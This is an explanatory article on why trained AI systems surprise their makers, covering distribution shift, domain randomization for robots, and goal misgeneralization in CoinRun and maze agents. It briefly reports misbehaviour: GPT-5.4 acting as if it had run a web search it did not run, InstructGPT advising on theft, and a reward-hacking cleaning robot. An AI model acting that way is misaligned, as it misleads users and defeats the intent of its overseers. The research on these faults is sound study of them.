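# Varied training data and human feedback as remedies for unexpected behaviour in deployed AI systems

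## Why trained systems surprise their makers, and what the two remedies are meant to do

In machine learning, engineers choose a flexible program, run it on many situations, measure how well it does, and let an algorithm adjust it until the measurements improve. They do not write the rules of behaviour themselves. Chatbots, image classifiers, robot controllers and driverless cars are all built wholly or partly this way. Many of them do well in training and testing, then do something their makers did not intend once they are in use.

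Developers have two standard remedies for unexpected behaviour, and each addresses a different fault. They can vary the training conditions, so that the system trains on more of the situations it will later meet. Or they can use human feedback in training, so that people as well as a fixed formula determine which behaviour counts as good.

### What training improves

Most current systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that when the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. Repeating this over a very large number of examples produces internal patterns that nobody wrote by hand.

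Training can measure a system's mistakes using examples or rewards. Each example pairs an input with a right answer, such as a photograph with the label "dog", and training narrows the gap between the network's output and that answer. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives a numerical reward instead of a right answer, and training makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely. Chatbot makers first train on an enormous number of examples, then on a mixture of selected examples and rewards. Training produces a policy, which is the rule the system follows to choose what to do in each situation.

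In either case training improves an average. Sort the training situations into kinds, let p be the share of each kind and e the rate at which the system fails on it, and the average error is

p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃ + …

Suppose that one in 10,000 of a car's training scenes shows a snow-covered road and that the system gets every one of them wrong. Snow then adds a hundredth of a percentage point to the average error. Hardly any developer would notice, and fixing the failure would barely lower the error that the training algorithm minimizes. If the car is then used in a city where one scene in ten shows snow, the system will fail at least a tenth of the time, even though its weights haven't changed.

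The p's in that sum describe the training distribution, which is the range of situations a system meets in training and how often it meets each. Developers usually set aside a random part of their data before training and test the system on it afterwards. This guards against a system that has merely memorised its examples, but the reserved data have the same p's as the rest. As D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, the test therefore guarantees only total performance on future data from the training distribution. It does not guarantee performance in any single rare situation or on data from anywhere else.

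### Shift, coverage and the open world

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) describes several ordinary causes. Sometimes the sample is skewed from the start, as when people assembling a collection of handwriting throw out the characters they cannot read. Sometimes conditions change after training. A model that predicts electricity demand from past use and weather goes wrong as the climate changes and households adopt renewable energy. With enough data and no shift, the average error in training approaches the average error in use, which is why machine learning works as often as it does. When there is a shift, the error in training is no longer a reliable guide to the error in use.

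Coverage is the extent to which training includes the situations that matter in use, which is different from the amount of data. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) give the example of a training set of cats and dogs with "holes" where whole breeds are missing. More pictures of the breeds already present would not fill them. A neural network usually does well between familiar examples because it interpolates, but outside them it extrapolates, which the notes describe as basically guessing.

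How far developers can close the holes depends on the setting. Much of machine learning assumes a closed world, in which developers know all the kinds of input in advance. *Open-environment Machine Learning* (Zhou, 2022) lists four things that conventional studies hold fixed: the set of possible labels, the features that describe each input, the distribution of the data, and the objective. Zhou gives the example of a forest disease monitor for which some of these conditions change. Its builders may train it in summer and want it to work all year, its sensors stop working as their batteries run down, and an invasive insect may bring in a disease that is not among the known labels.

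The forest is an open world, meaning a setting that keeps changing and whose possible situations cannot all be listed in advance. Public roads are also open worlds, as is the stream of requests that a chatbot receives. A board game is nearly closed because its rules fix every legal position, although there may be far too many positions to cover in training.

A system built on the closed-world assumption still produces output when the assumption fails. A classifier with a fixed list of answers, for example, has to pick one of them. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Open-world Machine Learning*, describe such models as overconfident because they assign unknown inputs to familiar classes. They give the example of a diagnostic model that learned from existing lung data and then faces COVID-19. These failures are surprising partly because the output for a strange input can look just like the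 output for a normal one.

### How a large test misses a rare event

Even without any shift, a test can be too small. Take an invented case. A driverless car company wants to know how its vehicles cope with a certain dangerous condition, perhaps an overturned lorry across both lanes, that arises on average once per million miles. The company drives a million test miles. If the condition strikes each mile independently, the chance of a mile without it is 1 − 1/1,000,000, and the chance of a million such miles in a row is

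(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37.

So the test has about a 37% chance of never encountering the condition. Once the company opens its service, the fleet encounters it about twice in the two million miles it drives each week.

A longer test helps, but it would take three million miles to give a 95% chance of at least one encounter. One encounter is little evidence of how a car copes, and the lorry is not the only rare condition on the roads. If there are a hundred such conditions, each as rare as the lorry, the million-mile test misses about 37 of them, and the fleet meets about 200 such events every week. The calculation also assumes that the test roads resemble the service roads. Testers who drove only in a city without snow would never see a snowdrift there, however far they drove.

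The hypothetical fleet is not large by present standards. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). That is nearly four million miles a week. Its total had passed 200 million by August 2026, by the company's own count in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). A condition that occurs once in a million miles would have come up about 200 times over that distance.

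For chatbots the gap between test and use is even wider. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical evaluation contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, even if it did not do so on the first try, and project how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful for planning, though a factor of ten is a wide margin where one failure could do serious harm.

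OpenAI researchers have tried to make pre-release tests more like real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an earlier model, kept the opening of each, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Among types of misbehaviour where a comparison was possible and whose frequency changed by at least half between releases, the method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, against 54% for a standard set of deliberately difficult prompts. Its worst error involved GPT-5.4, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This happened about 21 times as often in real use as the simulation had predicted. The researchers attributed most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments.

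They also acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations will probably not show up in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it, calculated as for the lorry, is a little under 10%. Old conversations also cannot contain the new uses that people find for a more capable model.

### Three sources of unexpected behaviour

Training data that covers too few situations is only one possible reason a system misbehaves. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish it from two others, and each of the three calls for a different remedy.

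The simplest fault is a coverage gap, in which a situation appeared rarely or never in training, so the system never learned to handle it. In that situation, it tends to behave clumsily or randomly.

A system can also surprise its makers when it has had plenty of practice but the examples or rewards favoured something other than what the designers wanted. A cleaning robot that earns a point for every gram of dust it picks up can raise its score by emptying its bag onto the carpet and collecting the same dust again. The fault is in the reward formula, not the robot's learning, so further training would only reinforce this behaviour.

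An ambiguous training signal is harder to spot. Every reward was correct, but more than one goal would have earned those rewards, and the system may have learned one that nobody intended. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI scheduler that arranges a woman's meetings with friends before the COVID-19 pandemic. She tends to meet them in restaurants, so "book a restaurant" and "book whatever she prefers" earn the same approval. When the pandemic arrives, she wants video calls, but a scheduler with the restaurant goal keeps booking restaurants. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. It differs from a coverage gap because the system still acts competently, but towards the wrong goal.

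The scheduler is hypothetical, but D'Amour and colleagues found the same underlying ambiguity in working systems. They trained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, varying only arbitrary details such as the random numbers that set the starting weights. The resulting models scored equally well on data held back from training but differed on stress tests, which probe behaviour that matters in practice. The training data did not determine which model emerged, so the result depended on something close to chance. Most of these models made predictions rather than pursuing goals, so the study supports the general mechanism but does not show how often whole systems end up with the wrong aim.

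It can be hard to tell which fault is present. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model that learned from human preferences, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues considered two explanations and did not settle on either. They first suspected that the training signal was ambiguous. If training contained few harmful questions, "give an informative answer" would have fitted the feedback as well as "be helpful but harmless". But they also knew that OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so the raters may have preferred the harmful answer, which would mean the signal itself was wrong.

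### What each remedy can reach

More varied training addresses coverage gaps directly, for example by adding snow where it was missing. It can also settle an ambiguous signal, but only if it includes situations in which the rival goals lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the danger in terms of the share of such situations in training and their share in use. The danger is greatest when the first is close to zero and the second is close to one. Adding restaurant bookings from a thousand more towns would teach the scheduler nothing about video calls. Variety helps little when the signal is wrong, because the dust-collecting robot would earn its points the same way in every house.

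The weakness of varied training data is that somebody has to choose the variations. Zhou says that generating many examples of possible changes ahead of time works only where people know, or can at least estimate, what will change and how. Shah and colleagues make a related point about features that stay constant throughout training without anyone thinking of them as features, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major war. Conditions that nobody has noticed are difficult to vary. This seems to mean that training data can cover more of an open world but never all of it.

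Human judgement addresses the wrong signal. People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not reduce to a formula, and they would not award points for dust from an emptied bag if they saw the bag being emptied. Their judgement enters learning in several forms:

- In a demonstration, a person performs the task and the system learns to imitate. Developers often use demonstrations as a starting point and refine the result by other means.
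- In a correction, a person improves on what the system did or takes over while it is acting. A veto only stops the system, without showing what it should have done instead.
- In a comparison, a person looks at two attempts and says which is better.
- In a rating, a person gives a single attempt a score, such as a thumbs-up or a number from 1 to 10.

Forms of feedback that are easier to give tend to carry less information. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), people generally find comparisons easier to give than ratings, because a rating has no fixed point of reference and raters struggle to stay consistent. But each comparison carries little information, and a system that learns from too few of them can attach its reward to the wrong feature. Vetoes are rarer and carry even less information, so the survey treats them as a supplement. *Reward Learning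 from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six forms across ten simulated control and driving tasks and found that the best form varied with the task. The study used feedback generated by computer from a known correct reward, so its results leave out the biases of real raters.

People also cannot score every attempt a system makes, since it may need millions of them to learn a task. Developers therefore often train a separate model on a limited number of human judgements and use it to score the system's attempts, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The system then learns from predictions of human judgement, and both the people and the model predicting their judgements can be wrong.

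Human judgement also has gaps in coverage, because raters assess only the behaviour that developers show them, and most of it comes from training situations. If raters never see a harmful question, or a pandemic, their approval is as ambiguous as any formula. Corrections, vetoes and ratings during real use do cover situations that training missed, but they come after the system has acted unless a person steps in beforehand.

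## A robot hand trained in varied simulations, and robots trained in many homes

More varied training should help most where the fault is a coverage gap, and the best evidence that it does comes from robotics. Real robots are slow to train and easy to break, so researchers often train them in simulation, where a computer can run thousands of copies at once and nothing can break. But every simulator has some errors in its physics, so a policy trained in simulation faces a distribution shift as soon as it controls a real robot.

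*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes an early success at OpenAI, in which a policy trained entirely in simulation controlled a real five-fingered hand as it turned the faces of a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn. The policy controlled the fingers to turn the top face by 90 degrees, or to roll the whole cube over and bring another face to the top. In training it earned reward for moving the cube closer to the target position, plus a bonus of 5 for each completed move, and lost 20 for dropping the cube. It accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated practice over several months.

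### Making the real world one more variation

The team began with a simulator that resembled the real equipment. They matched the simulated finger joints to measurements of the real ones, and they bevelled the edges of the simulated cube's pieces because perfectly square pieces locked up too easily. Then they deliberately made the simulator inaccurate in many ways. For each practice run, the computer drew new values for the size and mass of the cube, the friction, the strength of gravity, the delay between a command and the movement, and the slack in the motors. It also added noise to the sensor readings. A separate network estimated the cube's position from three camera images, and for its training the computer varied the lighting, the camera angles, the background and the look of every object.

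This method is called domain randomization. A policy trained in a single simulator can depend on that simulator's errors, for example by timing a push to suit a friction value that no real cube has. If the friction changes from run to run, the same push often fails, so training favours movements that work across the whole range. Real gravity doesn't vary, but varying it in simulation keeps the policy from relying on exactly how fast a simulated cube falls. If the ranges are wide enough, the real hand and cube behave like another sample from the training distribution, and the policy can interpolate to the real world instead of extrapolating to it, even if no single version of the simulator is accurate.

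Randomization made the camera network far more accurate on real images. Without it, the network's estimate of the cube's orientation was off by about 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images, which made it useless. With randomization, the error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

The policy also had a memory, which let it adjust to its current environment. In simulation, its first roll of the cube took about 5.6 seconds on average and later ones about 4. When the researchers changed the simulated physics partway through a run, the times jumped and then fell again. Although the researchers hadn't trained the policy to record the cube's properties, a small network given only the contents of the policy's memory correctly predicted whether the cube was larger or smaller than average more than 80% of the time. The network did little better than guessing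 for the cube's mass.

### Widening the ranges automatically

In ordinary domain randomization, people choose the ranges and keep them fixed throughout training. OpenAI did this in an earlier project, in which the same type of hand rolled a plain block, and spent months tuning the ranges. For the cube, the team automated the tuning with a method they named automatic domain randomization.

Training starts in a single environment, with every property set to a value measured on the real robot, so each range has zero width. From time to time the algorithm picks one property, sets it to the lower or upper end of its current range, draws all the others at random, and records how well the policy does. When it has enough results for that end of the range, it compares their average with two thresholds. For the upper end H of a range, with a fixed step size Δ, the rule is:

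- H becomes H + Δ if the average is at or above the high threshold;
- H becomes H − Δ if the average is at or below the low threshold;
- otherwise H stays where it is.

The lower end moves the same way, outwards when the policy does well and inwards when it does badly. The policy therefore always trains on a range it can mostly handle, which grows as the policy improves. By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the real figure is 9.8), the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres and its mass from 36 to 158 grams.

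Akkaya and colleagues compared the two methods on the block task, where a policy could score at most 50 successes in a row. They trained one policy with the old, manually set ranges and another with automatic ranges, for about 14 days each and with otherwise identical settings. In simulation, the manual policy averaged 42.5 successes and the automatic one 40.5. On the real hand, the manual policy averaged 2.7 and the automatic one 13.3, so choosing by simulated score would have selected the worse policy. A longer and larger run that reached even wider ranges averaged 32 on the real hand.

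### How well the hand handled the cube

Each policy had ten attempts at a fixed sequence of moves on the cube. The hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is physically as hard as solving a scrambled one and easier to set up correctly. Half the sequence took 15 face turns and the full sequence took 26, the most that any scramble requires.

| Training ranges and sensing | Average moves completed (of 50) | Reached 15 face turns | Reached 26 face turns |
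|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set, about two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, about two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, several months | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same policy, cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The famous result, in the third row, rests on two complete successes in ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly lie between about 3% and 56%. In the first three rows, electronic sensors inside the cube measured how far each face had turned. When the system had to work this out from camera images, it never completed the full sequence. The comparison with hand-set ranges is also a little unfair, because those ranges dated from the block project and nobody had retuned them for the new equipment. OpenAI described the task as "still not easy" in its announcement.

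The researchers then disturbed the hand in ways they had not trained for. They put a rubber glove on it, strapped some of its fingers together, covered it and the cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still managed several turns and rolls in every case, but the team did not count how often each disturbance caused a failure. The glove was less novel than it looked, since it changed the friction and the shape of the surface, and training had varied both. The researchers did measure failures in a related simulation test, in which they disabled a random finger joint partway through a run. Failures rose sharply and then declined as the policy adjusted, but it never did as well as with an intact hand.

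Domain randomization is still in everyday use. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, trained the low-level body controller of its Helix 02 system in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments, according to the company's *Introducing Helix 02*.

### Robots in homes they have never seen

The cube project involved one hand, one object and one cage. Most commercial robots work under similarly controlled conditions, which their owners take trouble to maintain. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that BMW added safety barriers and partitions when it tried a Figure humanoid at its South Carolina plant in 2025. Homes are uncontrolled, and each has its own furniture, drawer handles and clutter.

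Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, trained robots on data collected in many real homes. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Given "clean the bedroom", it first predicts the next step in words, such as "pick up the pillow", and then moves the robot's arms and wheels to carry it out. It learned mostly by imitating demonstrations, including about 400 hours of wheeled robots doing chores in roughly 100 homes.

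To test the effect of the number of homes, the researchers trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Every version got the same number of distinct training examples, so those trained on more homes saw less of each home. This let the researchers separate the effect of variety from that of the amount of data. They then tested each version in mock kitchens and bedrooms absent from the training data, on four chores: putting dishes in a sink, putting items in a drawer, putting laundry in a basket and making a bed. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations. The robots also got better at picking out the object named in an instruction, though more slowly for kinds of object that were missing from training.

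For comparison, the team trained another model with data from the test rooms. The model trained in 104 other locations did these chores about as well. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the company's own summary of the work, presents this as a sign that a relatively accessible amount of data is enough.

The result also depended on data from outside the hundred homes. Of the examples in the first phase of training, 97.6% came from other sources: robot arms fixed in place in other homes, robots in laboratories, and captioned images and questions from the web. When the researchers trained only on data from the 104 locations, performance fell sharply. A model trained only on the test rooms also performed significantly worse than the full model. Variety in tasks, robots and objects seems to have mattered at least as much as variety in rooms. In a separate test, the robots had to put unfamiliar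 kinds of object, such as a funnel or safety goggles, into a drawer. The full model succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 74% without the web data and 31% without the data from fixed arms in other homes.

A householder might also judge the π0.5 results less favourably than the main scores suggest, because those scores gave partial credit. A robot that put half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%. All four chores were in the training data, so the experiment tested new rooms but not new kinds of work. The robots still struggled with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that were physically hard to open. Sometimes an arm blocked the camera's view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, and sometimes a robot opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away. Training data from more homes might well fix the trouble with handles, but it is less clear that it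 would help with a spill hidden behind the robot's own arm, since π0.5 had little memory of what it had seen earlier.

In September 2026 Figure published a stricter test of a newer system, Helix 2.5, in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. Figure gave no partial credit, did not adjust the system to the new homes, and failed any trial in which a person had to step in for safety, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* by the Chinese technology outlet 腾讯科技. The robots completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

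Whole-task scoring is much harsher than partial credit. Tidying a living room meant putting away 13 to 15 toys. If a robot succeeds with each toy 96% of the time, independently, it will clear a room of 14 toys with probability

0.96^14 ≈ 0.56.

A robot with that record would score 96% under partial credit, so the 56% for Helix 2.5 doesn't mean that it was worse than π0.5. But a household would still find the job unfinished almost half the time. A system has to be very reliable at each step to be even moderately reliable at a whole chore.

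New tasks remain harder for these robots than new rooms. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a successor to π0.5 that folded laundry with a pair of industrial arms, although nobody had collected laundry data with those arms. When the team asked the model to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it completed part of the task after a few false starts and then got stuck. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. After a long search of the training data, the researchers found two episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, along with some related recordings from a public dataset. So the task was not entirely new, and the dataset was so large that even the developers found it hard to say what it covered.

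### What the variations leave out

Automatic domain randomization chooses how far to vary each property, but people still choose the properties. OpenAI's team tried to allow for effects they had not modelled by using randomly generated networks to disturb the simulation, which helps only to the extent that the missing effects resemble those disturbances. Performance can fall when conditions change in ways the ranges do not reflect. For example, the block project's policy originally averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand, but it averaged 4.0 when the team ran it again for the 2019 paper. The team attributed the drop to changes they had since made to the equipment and the simulation. Ten attempts per policy is a small sample, but the drop is large for a robot that had never left the laboratory.

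Training in real homes partly avoids this problem, because real kitchens have odd drawer handles even if nobody thought to vary them. The choice of homes still matters, since training in thirty houses in one prosperous part of California does little to prepare a robot for a flat in Lagos or a farmhouse in Poland. Varying the simulations or homes also doesn't teach a system the intended goal if a proxy goal earns the same reward in all of them.

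Very wide ranges can also make a policy too cautious. In the final ranges, the cube's weight varied about tenfold, from roughly 0.2 newtons (36 grams in weak gravity) to 2.2 newtons (158 grams in strong gravity). A policy that could not tell which cube it was holding would have to grip every one as if it were the heaviest, and move more cautiously than most of them required. Memory reduces this problem, but only after the hand has handled the cube for a while. Akkaya and colleagues noticed that the real hand seemed more likely to drop the cube early in an attempt, presumably because the policy did not yet have the information it needed.

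Wider ranges also made learning slower when the researchers trained new policies on fixed ranges of four different widths. They suspected that on a hard enough task a policy would never make progress, because its first attempts would earn too little reward to learn from. Starting with narrow ranges and widening them gradually avoids this problem, but training for the cube project still took months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines with 32 processor cores each.

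Real environments are expensive for a different reason, which is that somebody has to take robots or cameras into each one. Black and colleagues consider it infeasible to cover long chores such as cleaning a kitchen simply by collecting more robot data. Figure has tried to make access easier by partnering with Brookfield, a property company that owns more than 100,000 homes. In *Project Go-Big*, Figure announced the partnership as a source of training data.

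### Whether pretraining and better simulators lower the cost

Developers can reduce the cost of varied training data by pretraining a model once on a very broad collection of data, then adapting it to each job with much less. Figure's experiment supports this. The company trained two models with the same design and settings on the same task data, collected elsewhere, but pretrained only one of them on Index, its large collection of recordings of people going about ordinary activities. In the 30 unfamiliar homes, the pretrained model completed 56% of trials and the other completed 9%. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 also matched the success rate of the previous system, Helix 02, with half as much adaptation data, and did so in homes it had never seen, whereas Helix 02 had needed data from the place where it would work.

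The pretraining is enormous, however. 腾讯科技 reports that Index grows by about 35 minutes of human activity every second, equivalent to 2,100 people recording around the clock. At that rate, it takes under 12 minutes to add as many hours as π0.5 had from wheeled robots in homes, although recordings of people are a less direct guide to how a robot should move. Figure has also committed $3.5 billion of computing to training Helix. Pretraining requires heavy spending upfront but lowers the cost of each additional home, which makes sense for a company that hopes to sell robots to millions of households and much less for a small laboratory. Smaller developers can rent a pretrained model instead. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) offers the company's models for customers to adapt with their own data, and acknowledges that adapting such models otherwise takes computing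 power and complex data pipelines.

Simulators have also improved. Software can now generate simulated objects and rooms that people once had to build by hand, and *MolmoB0T* (2026) reports that enough of this variety removes the need for real training data in some tasks. Its policies trained only in simulation, then controlled real robots that moved unfamiliar objects on tabletops and opened doors. *SimScale* (2026) started with one human demonstration per policy and generated the rest. With 10 generated objects, it did better on average than rival simulation methods with 40 objects and 120 human demonstrations, and its performance rose as it generated more.

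*Zero-HLM* (2026) compared simulated with real demonstrations for a humanoid that walks to a table and handles objects there. In the original set-up, 100 simulated demonstrations worked about as well as 100 real ones. The researchers then moved the robot's starting point, the table or the objects. Across five such changes, a policy trained on 800 simulated demonstrations, which covered a wider range of arrangements, succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 23% for the policy trained on 100 real ones. The simulated set was larger and more varied, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from variety. The distinction may not matter much to a developer, because simulation makes it easy to add both demonstrations and variety.

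Some researchers use world models, which are networks that learn from video to predict how a scene will develop. In principle, a world model can supply knowledge of how things move that nobody has programmed into a simulator. Results so far are modest. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) trained one to control a robot arm, using about 800 simulated demonstrations per task and no real ones. The model succeeded in 35% of real trials on average. It did better than simpler policies trained on 10 or 50 real demonstrations, but they differed from it in design as well as data, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

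These methods have made varied training data much easier to produce than it was in 2019, and have taken robots from handling a single cube to working in whole rooms. Robots are still not dependable in homes that are new to them, and at least one manufacturer is planning for that. 1X, a rival of Figure, is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot with what it calls basic autonomy. Salvador notes that owners will be able to book a remote expert to supervise it through unfamiliar or complicated chores.

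## CoinRun and the maze mouse: how much variation teaches the right goal

A robot that has practised in a hundred homes may still have learned the wrong goal, if pursuing that goal earned the same reward as pursuing the right one in all of them. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in simple video games, where they can generate as many situations as they like, give the correct reward every time, and then change one detail to find out which goal the system learned.

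In the game CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play it by reinforcement learning. The network earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the trained player, or agent, in levels where the coin was somewhere else.

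The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right. This result was among the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization.

A simple success rate can hide the fault, because the coin often lies on the agent's path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that their agent picked up the moved coin in 59.1% of 50,000 levels. A crude program that only moved and jumped to the right at random picked it up in 55.5%, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it had even partly learned the goal. In one level the trained agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin visible behind it.

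Even "go right" is only an approximate description of what the agent learned. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time. But the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest prediction just before the wall, where the coin usually was in training. So the part that chooses actions and the part that predicts reward had learned different substitutes for the coin.

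### Why 100,000 levels did not help

The agent had trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps of play. Because the layouts and hazards differed from level to level, it could handle levels it had never seen. Agents that train on too few levels tend to memorise sequences of moves that fail on other levels.

But the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so "get the coin" and "go right" always earned the same reward. Another million levels of the same kind would not have distinguished the two goals. The variety of levels even made this failure possible, since an agent without general skill would have got stuck or died before it could run competently past a coin.

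Going right and getting the coin earned the same reward in training, so reward alone does not explain why the agent learned to go right. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one, either because it depends on simpler features or because the agent makes progress towards it more often. Going right is useful at almost every moment of a CoinRun level, while the coin matters only at the end.

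The researchers then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, made the agent run past the coin much less often in the test. Larger shares reduced this further. The levels with a randomly placed coin helped because an agent that ran to the right in them could miss the reward.

How far the object moves also matters. In another game, a mouse searched a maze for cheese that always lay in the top right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained mice with the cheese at a random spot within a region around the corner, using a larger region in each new training run. The mice improved as the region grew, but they kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. In a small region, the cheese was seldom exactly in the corner, but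 heading there was still a good way to find it.

### Measuring what the wrong goal costs

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* puts these observations into mathematical form. A level is one version of the environment, such as one maze with its walls, mouse and cheese in particular places. Let V(π, θ) be the average score that policy π earns in level θ under the intended goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. The analysis needs three definitions:

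- A proxy goal is a goal that calls for much the same behaviour as the intended one in most training levels, but for very different behaviour in some others. "Go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese".
- A distinguishing level is one in which a policy can pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still fall more than some amount C short of the best score for the intended goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is perfect for the proxy goal is also perfect for the intended one, so training there never discourages the proxy.
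- Regret is the shortfall between the best score anyone could get in a level and the score the policy gets:

regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ), where the maximum is over all policies π′.

If the cheese is a short walk away and the mouse goes to an empty corner instead, its regret is close to 1. If walls cut the cheese off completely, its regret is 0, because any mouse would score 0 in that maze.

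The researchers used regret instead of looking for levels with low scores because agents also score low when the cheese is unreachable. When they tried selecting for low scores in the version with cheese in the corner, about 80% of the mazes their algorithm collected were impossible to solve, compared with about 18% of those from the ordinary generator. Agents trained on the collected mazes did badly even in ordinary mazes.

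The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β in use. CoinRun originally had α = 0.

### Why a good average is not enough

Ordinary training maximises the average score over a fixed range of levels, but never perfectly. Let the tolerance ε be the largest shortfall from the best possible average that training might leave. Under Theorem 1, if α is no larger than ε, some policy falls within the tolerance in training but pursues the proxy goal perfectly in use, where it falls more than βC short of the best score.

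The proof constructs such a policy, one that pursues the proxy goal in every level. By definition, it loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels, and it loses at most 1 in the distinguishing levels because scores run from 0 to 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within ε. In use, it loses more than C in a share β of levels.

Suppose that α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02 in a simplified CoinRun, where getting the coin scores 1, missing it scores 0, and a perfect player always gets it. Any policy that averages at least 0.98 in training then counts as good enough. Compare two imperfect policies:

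| Policy | Average in training | Score where the coin has moved | Highest regret in any level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs to the end and always misses a moved coin | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| Goes for the coin, but fails 1.5% of the time in every level | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.015 |

Both policies pass the test, and the one with the wrong goal has the higher average. A developer who chose between them by training score would pick the policy that is useless once the coin moves. If α were 0.03, the runner would average 0.97 and fail.

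Theorem 1 shows only that a policy with the wrong goal can pass. Whether training finds such a policy depends on which goals are easier to learn, and the theorem does not account for this. Developers also rarely know ε, because they would need to know the best possible score. They therefore cannot use the theorem to predict whether it will be enough for 1% of levels to be distinguishing.

### Why minimizing the worst regret rules it out

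The alternative is to judge each policy by its regret on the mix of levels that is worst for it, and to look for the policy whose worst case is smallest. This is the minimax regret objective. Under Theorem 2, any policy within ε of the best possible value of this objective is also within ε of the best possible score in use, whatever mix of levels it meets there. The argument is short:

1. A policy that played every level perfectly would have no regret anywhere, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0.
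2. A policy within ε of that smallest value therefore has a regret of at most ε on its worst mix of levels.
3. The mix it meets in use cannot be worse for it than the worst one, so its regret there is also at most ε.

In the example, the runner has a regret of 1 whenever the coin has moved, so it fails by a wide margin, while the slightly clumsy coin-seeker passes. This holds even if moved coins are rare in training, because the worst-case mix can consist entirely of levels with moved coins. The developer also doesn't need to guess that "go right" is the proxy, because any wrong goal that loses a lot of reward on some levels produces high regret there.

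The argument assumes that the agent can observe everything that matters about its level. If the cheese were invisible, no mouse could take the best route in every maze, so some regret would be unavoidable and the guarantee would be weaker. It also assumes that the levels met in use belong to the set from which the worst mix can be drawn. An ε of 0.02 is much harder to achieve here than in ordinary training, because the policy has to come that close to perfect on its worst levels, not just on average. Theorem 2 describes a policy that meets this standard but does not show that any existing training method will find one.

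### Selecting levels by regret in three mazes

Methods that approximate this objective are a form of environment design, in which an algorithm chooses training levels to suit the agent's current weaknesses. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes this as a game between a teacher that generates levels and a student. Domain randomization, the method behind OpenAI's robot hand, is the special case in which the teacher assigns every level the same value and so picks at random.

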